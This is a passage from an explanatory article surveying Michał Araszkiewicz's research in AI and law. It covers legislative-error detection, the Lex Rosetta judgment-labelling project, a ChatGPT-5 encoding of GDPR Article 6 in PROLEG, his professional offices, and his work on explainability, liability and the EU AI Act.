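The drafter then looks for a reading that would make the text work. Counting pubs as restaurants goes against the ordinary meaning of the words, and the first two provisions treat them as different things. Extending the mayor's power to pubs by analogy is not allowed, because lawyers may not extend a public authority's powers in that way. Accepting that there are no licensed pubs leaves the first provision without any use. Since none of these readings works, the text contains an error and needs amending. Something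 close to this has happened in Poland, where administrative courts found a genuine gap in a provision similar to one that let a mayor collect a payment but authorised nobody to calculate it.

The frames let a program find an empty slot or an overlap between two provisions, which is the easier part of the analysis. A lawyer still has to say which readings are possible and which rules forbid them. Araszkiewicz and Zurek present the model as semi-formal, and they checked the pub example by hand.

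Enrico Francesconi, of the Italian National Research Council and the European Parliament, contributed technology for encoding legislation as linked data. In the same year, *Identification of Contradictions in Regulation*, by Araszkiewicz, Francesconi and Zurek, applied it to a real conflict from a 2006 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An EU directive required an environmental assessment before a developer got planning permission. British rules allowed the assessment only at the "outline" permission stage, not later, when the authority approved the details it had reserved.

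The researchers encoded both duties by hand, with the same slots for the authority, the action, the project and the timing. They also recorded that "outline planning permission" is a narrower concept than "planning permission". A program comparing the two entries can then detect that their timing conditions differ. This is a good example of a mismatch that a drafter might miss, but the court had identified the conflict fifteen years earlier, and the researchers knew what to look for when they chose which concepts to encode. Using a narrower term is not always a breach, so an expert still has to judge each warning.

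In *Identification of Legislative Errors*, Araszkiewicz, Francesconi and Zurek (2023) combined the two lines of work. They gave criteria for choosing which provisions to compare, brought back the constraining rules, and implemented the approach with semantic technologies, again on one real example. The number of false alarms the method would raise on a whole statute is unknown.

### Lex Rosetta: labelling judgments in six languages

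*Lex Rosetta* (Savelka, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) is a machine-learning project, unlike most of Araszkiewicz's work. He was one of its nineteen authors and the only one at a Polish institution. The project tested whether a program trained to label the parts of judgments from one country could do the same for judgments from another. The labels were background (the facts and the case's history), analysis (the court's reasoning) and outcome. Such a program would let a lawyer search a large collection of judgments for the reasoning alone, where anyone filling in a Case Frame would also have to look.

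The teams collected 807 court decisions and labelled all 89,661 sentences by hand. The decisions form eight collections, two from the United States and one each from Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. The Polish collection has 101 decisions that mention a "democratic country ruled by law", from trial courts up to the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Tribunal. Only one person labelled it, presumably Araszkiewicz, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators.

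The program used an existing multilingual model, LASER, to turn each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers even in different languages. A neural network then processed a judgment's sentences in order and labelled each one. The researchers removed section headings because they would have made the task too easy. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of the program's labels that were right with the share of the true labels it found, and has a maximum of 1.

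Programs trained on a single collection averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 on the other seven, compared with 0.51 for random guessing, and beat guessing in 54 of 56 pairings. In seven of eight cases, training on all seven other collections together beat training on the best single one. In six of eight cases, adding the target country's own decisions to the pool gave a better overall score than using those decisions alone. Savelka and colleagues did not claim statistical significance for any of these results because they had so few collections to compare.

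The Polish results also show what an overall score can hide:

| Training data | Overall F1 on Polish decisions | F1 for outcome sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Germany | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Czech Republic | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| All seven other collections | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Poland only | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| All eight collections | 0.94 | 0.65 |

A program could score 0.88 on Polish judgments while finding almost none of the sentences that state who won, because those sentences made up only 1.4 percent of the Polish collection. The network missed them because it had learned to rely on the order of sentences as well as their meaning, and Polish and German judgments put the outcome at the beginning while the others put it at the end. This is why the German collection was the only useful single source for Polish outcomes, although the Czech one was better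 overall.

The team published the data and the code. The scores are now outdated because they were obtained before researchers could use large language models to produce such labels.

### Turning the GDPR into a program

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (January 2026) uses a language model of that kind, but only for the first draft. For this paper, researchers in Kraków, Tokyo, Ishikawa, Bochum and Alberta worked together on Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation.

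PROLEG is a programming language for legal rules, built on the logic language Prolog and first designed for Japanese civil law. A PROLEG program separates general rules from their exceptions, much as lawyers do, and draws a diagram of how it reached its answer.

The researchers gave a customised ChatGPT-5 one fixed prompt with five stages. The model had to find the relevant recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation), find related articles, combine everything into a detailed rule, restate it in if-then form, and write it as a Prolog program. The team chose Prolog for the last stage because language models handle it better than PROLEG, and then converted the result to PROLEG. Legal experts then checked the if-then rules, PROLEG specialists checked the code, and a third group wrote test cases.

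In one case, a financial institution collects people's data with their consent and uses it for marketing, among other things. One customer withdraws consent and asks the institution to stop, but it intends to carry on. PROLEG evaluates the conditions and exceptions one by one, and a diagram marks each as a success or a failure. The chain ends in failure, which means further processing is unlawful. A lawyer would have known that at once, but the diagram lets anyone who doubts the answer see which condition failed. The workflow runs the rules only after the experts have vetted them, so the diagram is little evidence of how good the model's first draft was.

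Some of the faults the experts listed were structural. For consent, the model put the right to withdraw in a sub-rule but the duty to prove consent in the main rule, and left out the requirement that a request for consent be clear and distinguishable from other matters. For contracts, it added compliance with the GDPR's general principles as a condition. Those principles apply to all processing, but the model did not add them to every rule. It also sometimes added the condition "data is processed", which any rule about lawful processing already presupposes.

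Other faults changed the law:

- The model wrote that consent is not freely given if a service depends on it unnecessarily. In the GDPR this is one consideration among several, and a matter of degree.
- In a sub-rule on steps taken before a contract, it dropped the requirement that the person whose data is at stake must have asked for them.
- It introduced an "EU legal mandate", a phrase that does not occur in the source text.
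- It narrowed "vital interest" to life and physical integrity. The experts thought that private property could qualify too.

In the first of these, the model treated a reason that a court should weigh as a rule that decides the case, which is the mistake that factors are meant to prevent. The last is debatable, because the GDPR's recitals explain vital interests mainly in terms of life and physical integrity, and the prompt required the model to use the recitals.

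The model also gave slightly different lists of related provisions when the researchers repeated the prompt on the same article. For consent, it missed the provisions on automated decisions and transfers of data abroad. The researchers describe these faults without counting them, so there is no error rate to compare with another model's or a human drafter's. They call the study a proof of concept, limited to one model and one article, and conclude that expert checking remains essential. They plan to improve the prompt, starting with an instruction not to paraphrase the GDPR's wording.

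## Which offices does Araszkiewicz hold, and what does the work on AI regulation say?

Two of Araszkiewicz's partners in these projects have also helped him run IAAIL, which organizes the ICAIL conference. Francesconi was IAAIL's president in 2020–2021, and Šavelka was its vice-president in mid-2026.

### Offices in AI and Law

IAAIL is a nonprofit association with members worldwide, and its main activity is the conference. Araszkiewicz joined its executive committee in 2016 and became Secretary-Treasurer in the 2020–2021 committee. He succeeded Anne Gardner, an American lawyer and computer scientist who had held the office since 2008. IAAIL's *Past Executive Committees* lists him in the post until 2025, and IAAIL still listed him as Secretary-Treasurer in June 2026.

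In August 2025, as part of the job, Araszkiewicz (2025) issued the *Call for Expressions of Interest to Host ICAIL 2027*, which asked universities to bid for the conference. A host needs room for 200 to 300 people over five days and a plan for sponsors to fund about twenty travel grants for doctoral students and early-career researchers. ICAIL had taken place every second year since 1987, and IAAIL's website describes it as biennial, but the call shows that Singapore was due to follow Chicago (2025) after one year, with the next conference planned for 2027.

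JURIX, a Dutch-based foundation, has held a conference every year since 1988. The Jagiellonian University hosted the 2014 conference on 10–12 December, and Araszkiewicz's paper on the role of legal scholarship in reasoning about statutes comes first in the proceedings. The entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, *27. JURIX 2014*, lists the editor, Rinke Hoekstra, but no local organisers, so it doesn't show what part Araszkiewicz had in running the event. He has also sat on the JURIX steering committee, according to an undated Copernicus Festival profile that gives no term of office.

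The same profile puts him on the board of ARGDIAP, a Polish association for the study of argumentation, dialogue and persuasion. According to Jagiellonian University, he co-founded it. In 2014 he co-wrote a manifesto for what its signatories called the Polish school of argumentation. Both profiles also list him as an expert at INPRIS, the law and society institute. INPRIS's own profile, also undated, links him to the economic side of a project on legal advice in Poland. He also wrote or co-wrote four chapters of a 2021 book on free legal aid, including one on how information technology could support it.

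Araszkiewicz was on the editorial board of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, the field's main journal, in May 2024, according to Springer's *Editors*. The journal has also published the histories of the field that he co-wrote. The first, published in 2012 with Trevor Bench-Capon as lead author, covered 25 years of ICAIL through fifty papers. In 2022 the journal marked its thirtieth anniversary with four articles, one on each decade and a fourth made up of overviews. Araszkiewicz is an author of all four and the first author of the fourth.

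The books he has edited are mostly about legal theory. *Problems of Normativity, Rules and Rule-following* (2014), edited with three colleagues, is about what it means for a rule to bind anyone. His own chapter discusses whether legal rules are defeasible, or open to unwritten exceptions. *Logic in the Theory and Practice of Lawmaking* (2015), edited with Płeszka, deals with writing statutes rather than applying them.

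### Legal practice

Araszkiewicz is a *radca prawny*, usually translated as attorney-at-law or legal adviser. This is one of Poland's two main professions of practising lawyer, along with the *adwokat*, and members of both advise clients and represent them in court. *Sztuczna Inteligencja* ("Artificial Intelligence"), his November 2020 slides for a regional finance forum, lists him as a partner in the firm Araszkiewicz Cichoń Araszkiewicz, with contracts, new technologies and negotiation as his practice areas (Araszkiewicz, 2020). No evidence with a later date confirms the partnership, but a conference programme from April 2026 still gives his title as *radca prawny*.

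He has served on the council of the profession's regional chamber in Kraków since 2016. By 2020 he was also on its presidium, the smaller group that leads the council. Some of his writing concerns legal practice. In a 2015 article, he and Marcin Sala-Szczypiński considered whether a client's instructions bind the lawyer who argues the case, and who answers for the result. In 2022 the two were among the editors of a book for the chamber's fortieth anniversary, and Araszkiewicz contributed a chapter on how theories of legal reasoning relate to practice.

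### Explanation and justification

Araszkiewicz began writing about the explainability, liability and regulation of AI around 2018. In the 2020 slides he compares symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, with "black-box" systems that learn from data. He describes symbolic AI as almost fully transparent and highly reliable, but poor at learning and hard to scale up. Black-box systems, he says, can learn and may scale, but they make mistakes, at a rate researchers can measure. In many cases even their designers cannot explain how they arrive at a result. This is the problem his writing on these three topics starts from, and his own models do not have it.

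*Sztuczna Inteligencja i prawo do wyjaśnienia* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Explanation"; Araszkiewicz, 2018) discusses the proposal that people should have a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm that affects them. The abstract presents this impersonally, as a proposal others have made. Araszkiewicz adds that when a system processes legal information, an explanation is not enough, and the decision also needs a rational justification.

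Suppose a program refuses someone a disability benefit. An engineer might explain that the applicant's age and work history pushed a score below a threshold. That explanation could describe the program accurately without giving the applicant a legal reason for the refusal. Araszkiewicz leaves open whether AI can help to find such reasons.

He developed the distinction with Grzegorz J. Nalepa, a Kraków computer scientist. *Building Trust to AI Systems Through Explainability* (Nalepa, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2019) separates technical explanation, which describes how a system draws its inferences, from normative explanation, which presents the rules and values the system follows or ought to follow. A normative explanation should also cover the limits on what the system may do and what happens if it crosses them. People can then form reasonable expectations of the system, and the law can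 protect those expectations much as it protects trust between the parties to a contract.

Lawyers disagreed at the time about whether the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. Nalepa and colleagues thought it more useful to ask what the right would contain and what someone could claim if an organisation breached it. They also made the stranger suggestion that an explanation serves primarily to build trust and only secondarily to show how the model works. This is risky because a bank could win a customer's trust with a reassuring account of its loan software that has little to do with why the software turned the customer down.

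Araszkiewicz's other text in the same volume, *Extended Preface*, is a better guide on this point. In it, Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and colleagues (2019) define explainability as a balance between how well people can understand a description and how accurately it represents the system. The right balance depends on the audience, since a patient and a data scientist need different things. But they insist that people should come to understand the model itself, not a radically reduced picture of it. They also argue that data alone cannot justify a legal decision, because past decisions record what courts and officials have done, and a lawyer may always argue that the practice was wrong.

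Both texts come from XAILA, a series of workshops on explainable AI and law that Araszkiewicz and Nalepa organised with others. The first took place at JURIX in Groningen in December 2018 and the second in Madrid a year later, with just over thirty participants. A workshop planned for ICAIL 2019 in Montreal did not take place because too few people submitted papers, although many had registered. The organisers' *Preface* (2022) reports 853 registrations for the online workshop at ICAIL in June 2021, against 1,240 for the main conference. Registering for an online event takes little effort, so the audience may have been much smaller. A fifth workshop followed in Vilnius in December 2021.

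### Who is responsible for an intelligent system?

By 2021 XAILA's four organisers, Araszkiewicz among them, had added responsibility to the workshops' subject. In their call for papers, they called the ethical perspective "much too vague" to give constructive results and argued that responsibility and accountability are primarily legal questions. They did not think existing law could already answer those questions, because lawyers developed the concepts of fault, foreseeability and causation by watching and judging human behaviour, and these concepts transfer badly to machines.

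Araszkiewicz and Nalepa had already written a chapter on this, *Legal Responsibility of Intelligent Systems*, for *An Introductory Guide to Artificial Intelligence for Legal Professionals* (González-Espejo and Pavón, 2020). The chapter covers how a system's design affects the legal analysis, which types of liability could apply, and what difference explainability makes. Their 2019 paper cites it for the point that fault, negligence and causation need reinterpreting.

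Courts could avoid some of the difficulty if liability did not depend on fault. In the 2020 slides, Araszkiewicz summarises, without endorsing, a European Parliament proposal of October 2020 that took this approach for high-risk systems. Operators of these systems would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the operators had done nothing wrong. They would also have to carry insurance, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious non-material harm. Operators of other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, and could avoid liability by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, started it up properly, monitored it and installed its updates.

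According to the 2019 preface, any risk-based approach is more complicated than clear rules because someone has to assess the risk in each case, and there is more than one method for doing so. The preface also notes that European regulators tend to require compliance with set standards in advance, whether or not harm follows. The European Commission followed this practice when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

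### The AI Act paper

Araszkiewicz's main work on AI regulation is *The Artificial Intelligence Act* (Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz, 2022), a short paper for an Amsterdam workshop in June 2022. He wrote it with Nalepa and with Radosław Pałosz, a colleague from the Department of Legal Theory. Others had already examined the draft Act as EU law and as technology law, but the three thought a view from general legal theory was missing. The draft had 85 articles, which banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and placed most duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems.

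The paper uses two theories. The first comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who argued in 1913 that lawyers use "right" for several different things. He sorted them into pairs, so that whenever one person holds a position, someone else holds the matching one:

| One party has | The other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right (or claim) | Duty | A lender can demand repayment, and the borrower must repay |
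| Privilege | No-right | A landowner may walk on her land, and her neighbour cannot demand that she stay off it |
| Power | Liability | A landlord can end a lease by giving notice, and the tenant is exposed to losing it |
| Immunity | Disability | A voter keeps the vote whatever the town council decides, because the council cannot take it away |

"Liability" here means being open to a change in one's legal position, not having to pay damages. Hohfeld's positions also have opposites. A person under a duty to do something lacks the privilege of not doing it, and someone with an immunity is free of the corresponding liability. These links let a lawyer or a program work out positions that a statute doesn't state. Later logicians refined the scheme into 255 distinct relations, by the paper's count, and showed that a computer could handle them.

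Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz want to know which legal positions, stated and unstated, the AI Act creates. They expect three main groups: the obligations of providers, the powers of national authorities and of the bodies that certify AI systems, and the rights of people affected by decisions made with AI.

One provision they discuss requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use. (They cite it as Article 15.2, but in the draft it is Article 13(2).) If a company sells a bank a program that scores loan applicants, the duty to provide instructions falls on the company, though this is stated elsewhere in the draft and the provision itself mentions only the system and its instructions. To apply Hohfeld's scheme, one then has to ask who holds the matching right. If it is the bank, the bank can demand the instructions. If the company owes the duty only to the state, the bank can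 only complain to an authority. That authority has a power to order corrections, so the company has a liability. The provision gives a rejected applicant nothing, because the instructions are for the system's users, which in the draft means the bank.

The paper stops before this step and uses the provision to show how detailed the analysis has to be. The information must be concise, complete, correct and clear. It must also be relevant, accessible and comprehensible to users, which depends on who the users are. A page of error statistics may be comprehensible to the bank's analyst but useless to a branch clerk. So the duty exists in the abstract, but nobody can determine its full content without looking at a particular case. Other duties are incomplete because they refer to technical standards that did not yet exist.

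For the cases that need judgement the paper turns to its second theory, Alexy's division between rules and principles, which Araszkiewicz had already used in his 2010 paper on balancing. It builds on Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, who held that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way. For Alexy, a principle commands that something be achieved as far as the law and the facts allow. An outweighed principle stays in force, but when two rules conflict, the paper explains, one of them is invalid. (That is a little too strict on rules. Lawyers often save both by treating the narrower one as an exception, as the parenting plan system did.)

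The bank's instructions involve both kinds of norm. A rule governs whether the program must come with instructions, and it either did or did not. How complete they must be is a matter of degree, and "complete" is in tension with "concise". More detail would protect loan applicants from misuse of the scores, but it costs the company money and may reveal how its product works. An authority that decided how much detail is required would in effect create a special rule for the situation, for instance that instructions for credit-scoring software must give error rates by age group.

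Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz expect most conflicts under the Act to be between fundamental rights and innovation. They find both concerns in the draft, which required "appropriate" management of training data and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, but also stated that testing need not go beyond what a system's purpose requires. In their view, the frequent use of "reasonable" and "appropriate" shows that the principles of risk control always have limits.

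They conclude mostly with a research programme, which would involve listing the positions the Act creates, separating those that are clear in the abstract from those that need balancing, and describing how the balancing would go. They claim that only this can give a general answer to how the Act will work, which is too strong, because courts, regulators and standards bodies will produce their own answers whether or not a theorist has finished the list. The narrower claim that such a list would expose overlaps and gaps in the text is more convincing. They also want to ask whether the Act would bring about what its makers intended, a question they take from the chapter Araszkiewicz and Płeszka wrote for their 2015 book on lawmaking. The department's list of his publications, which runs to 2023, includes no inventory of the Act's positions.

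The list could also be the basis for software that applies the Act or predicts decisions under it. The three point out the paradox that the Act would govern this software too, so the program would be assessing the legality of its own operation. The paradox is strongest for tools that help judges interpret and apply the law, which the draft classed as high-risk. Most of the duties would probably not have applied to a company's in-house compliance checker.

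### The Act since 2022

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, with 113 articles and a new chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It kept the provision on instructions almost word for word, but changed "users" to "deployers". The bigger change for Araszkiewicz's subject is Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rejected loan applicant, whom the provision on instructions did not help, could at least ask the bank what part the score played. Article 86 does not expressly require the legal justification that Araszkiewicz called for in 2018. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), an article in the Polish law journal *Studia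 Prawnicze KUL*, discusses problems with this right.

A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus also gave providers more time, postponing the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. These include the duty to supply instructions, so four years after the paper no authority has had to decide how complete the instructions must be.

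Araszkiewicz has continued to speak about AI to other lawyers. KIRP's *Dzień Sztucznej Inteligencji dla Radców Prawnych i Adwokatów* (2026), the programme for an AI day for both branches of the Polish legal profession, lists him for a twenty-minute talk on "AI and the provision of legal assistance". The other talks ranged from AI in law firms to copyright in training data and liability insurance. The programme includes only titles, and his does not indicate whether lawyers should welcome these tools or be wary of them.
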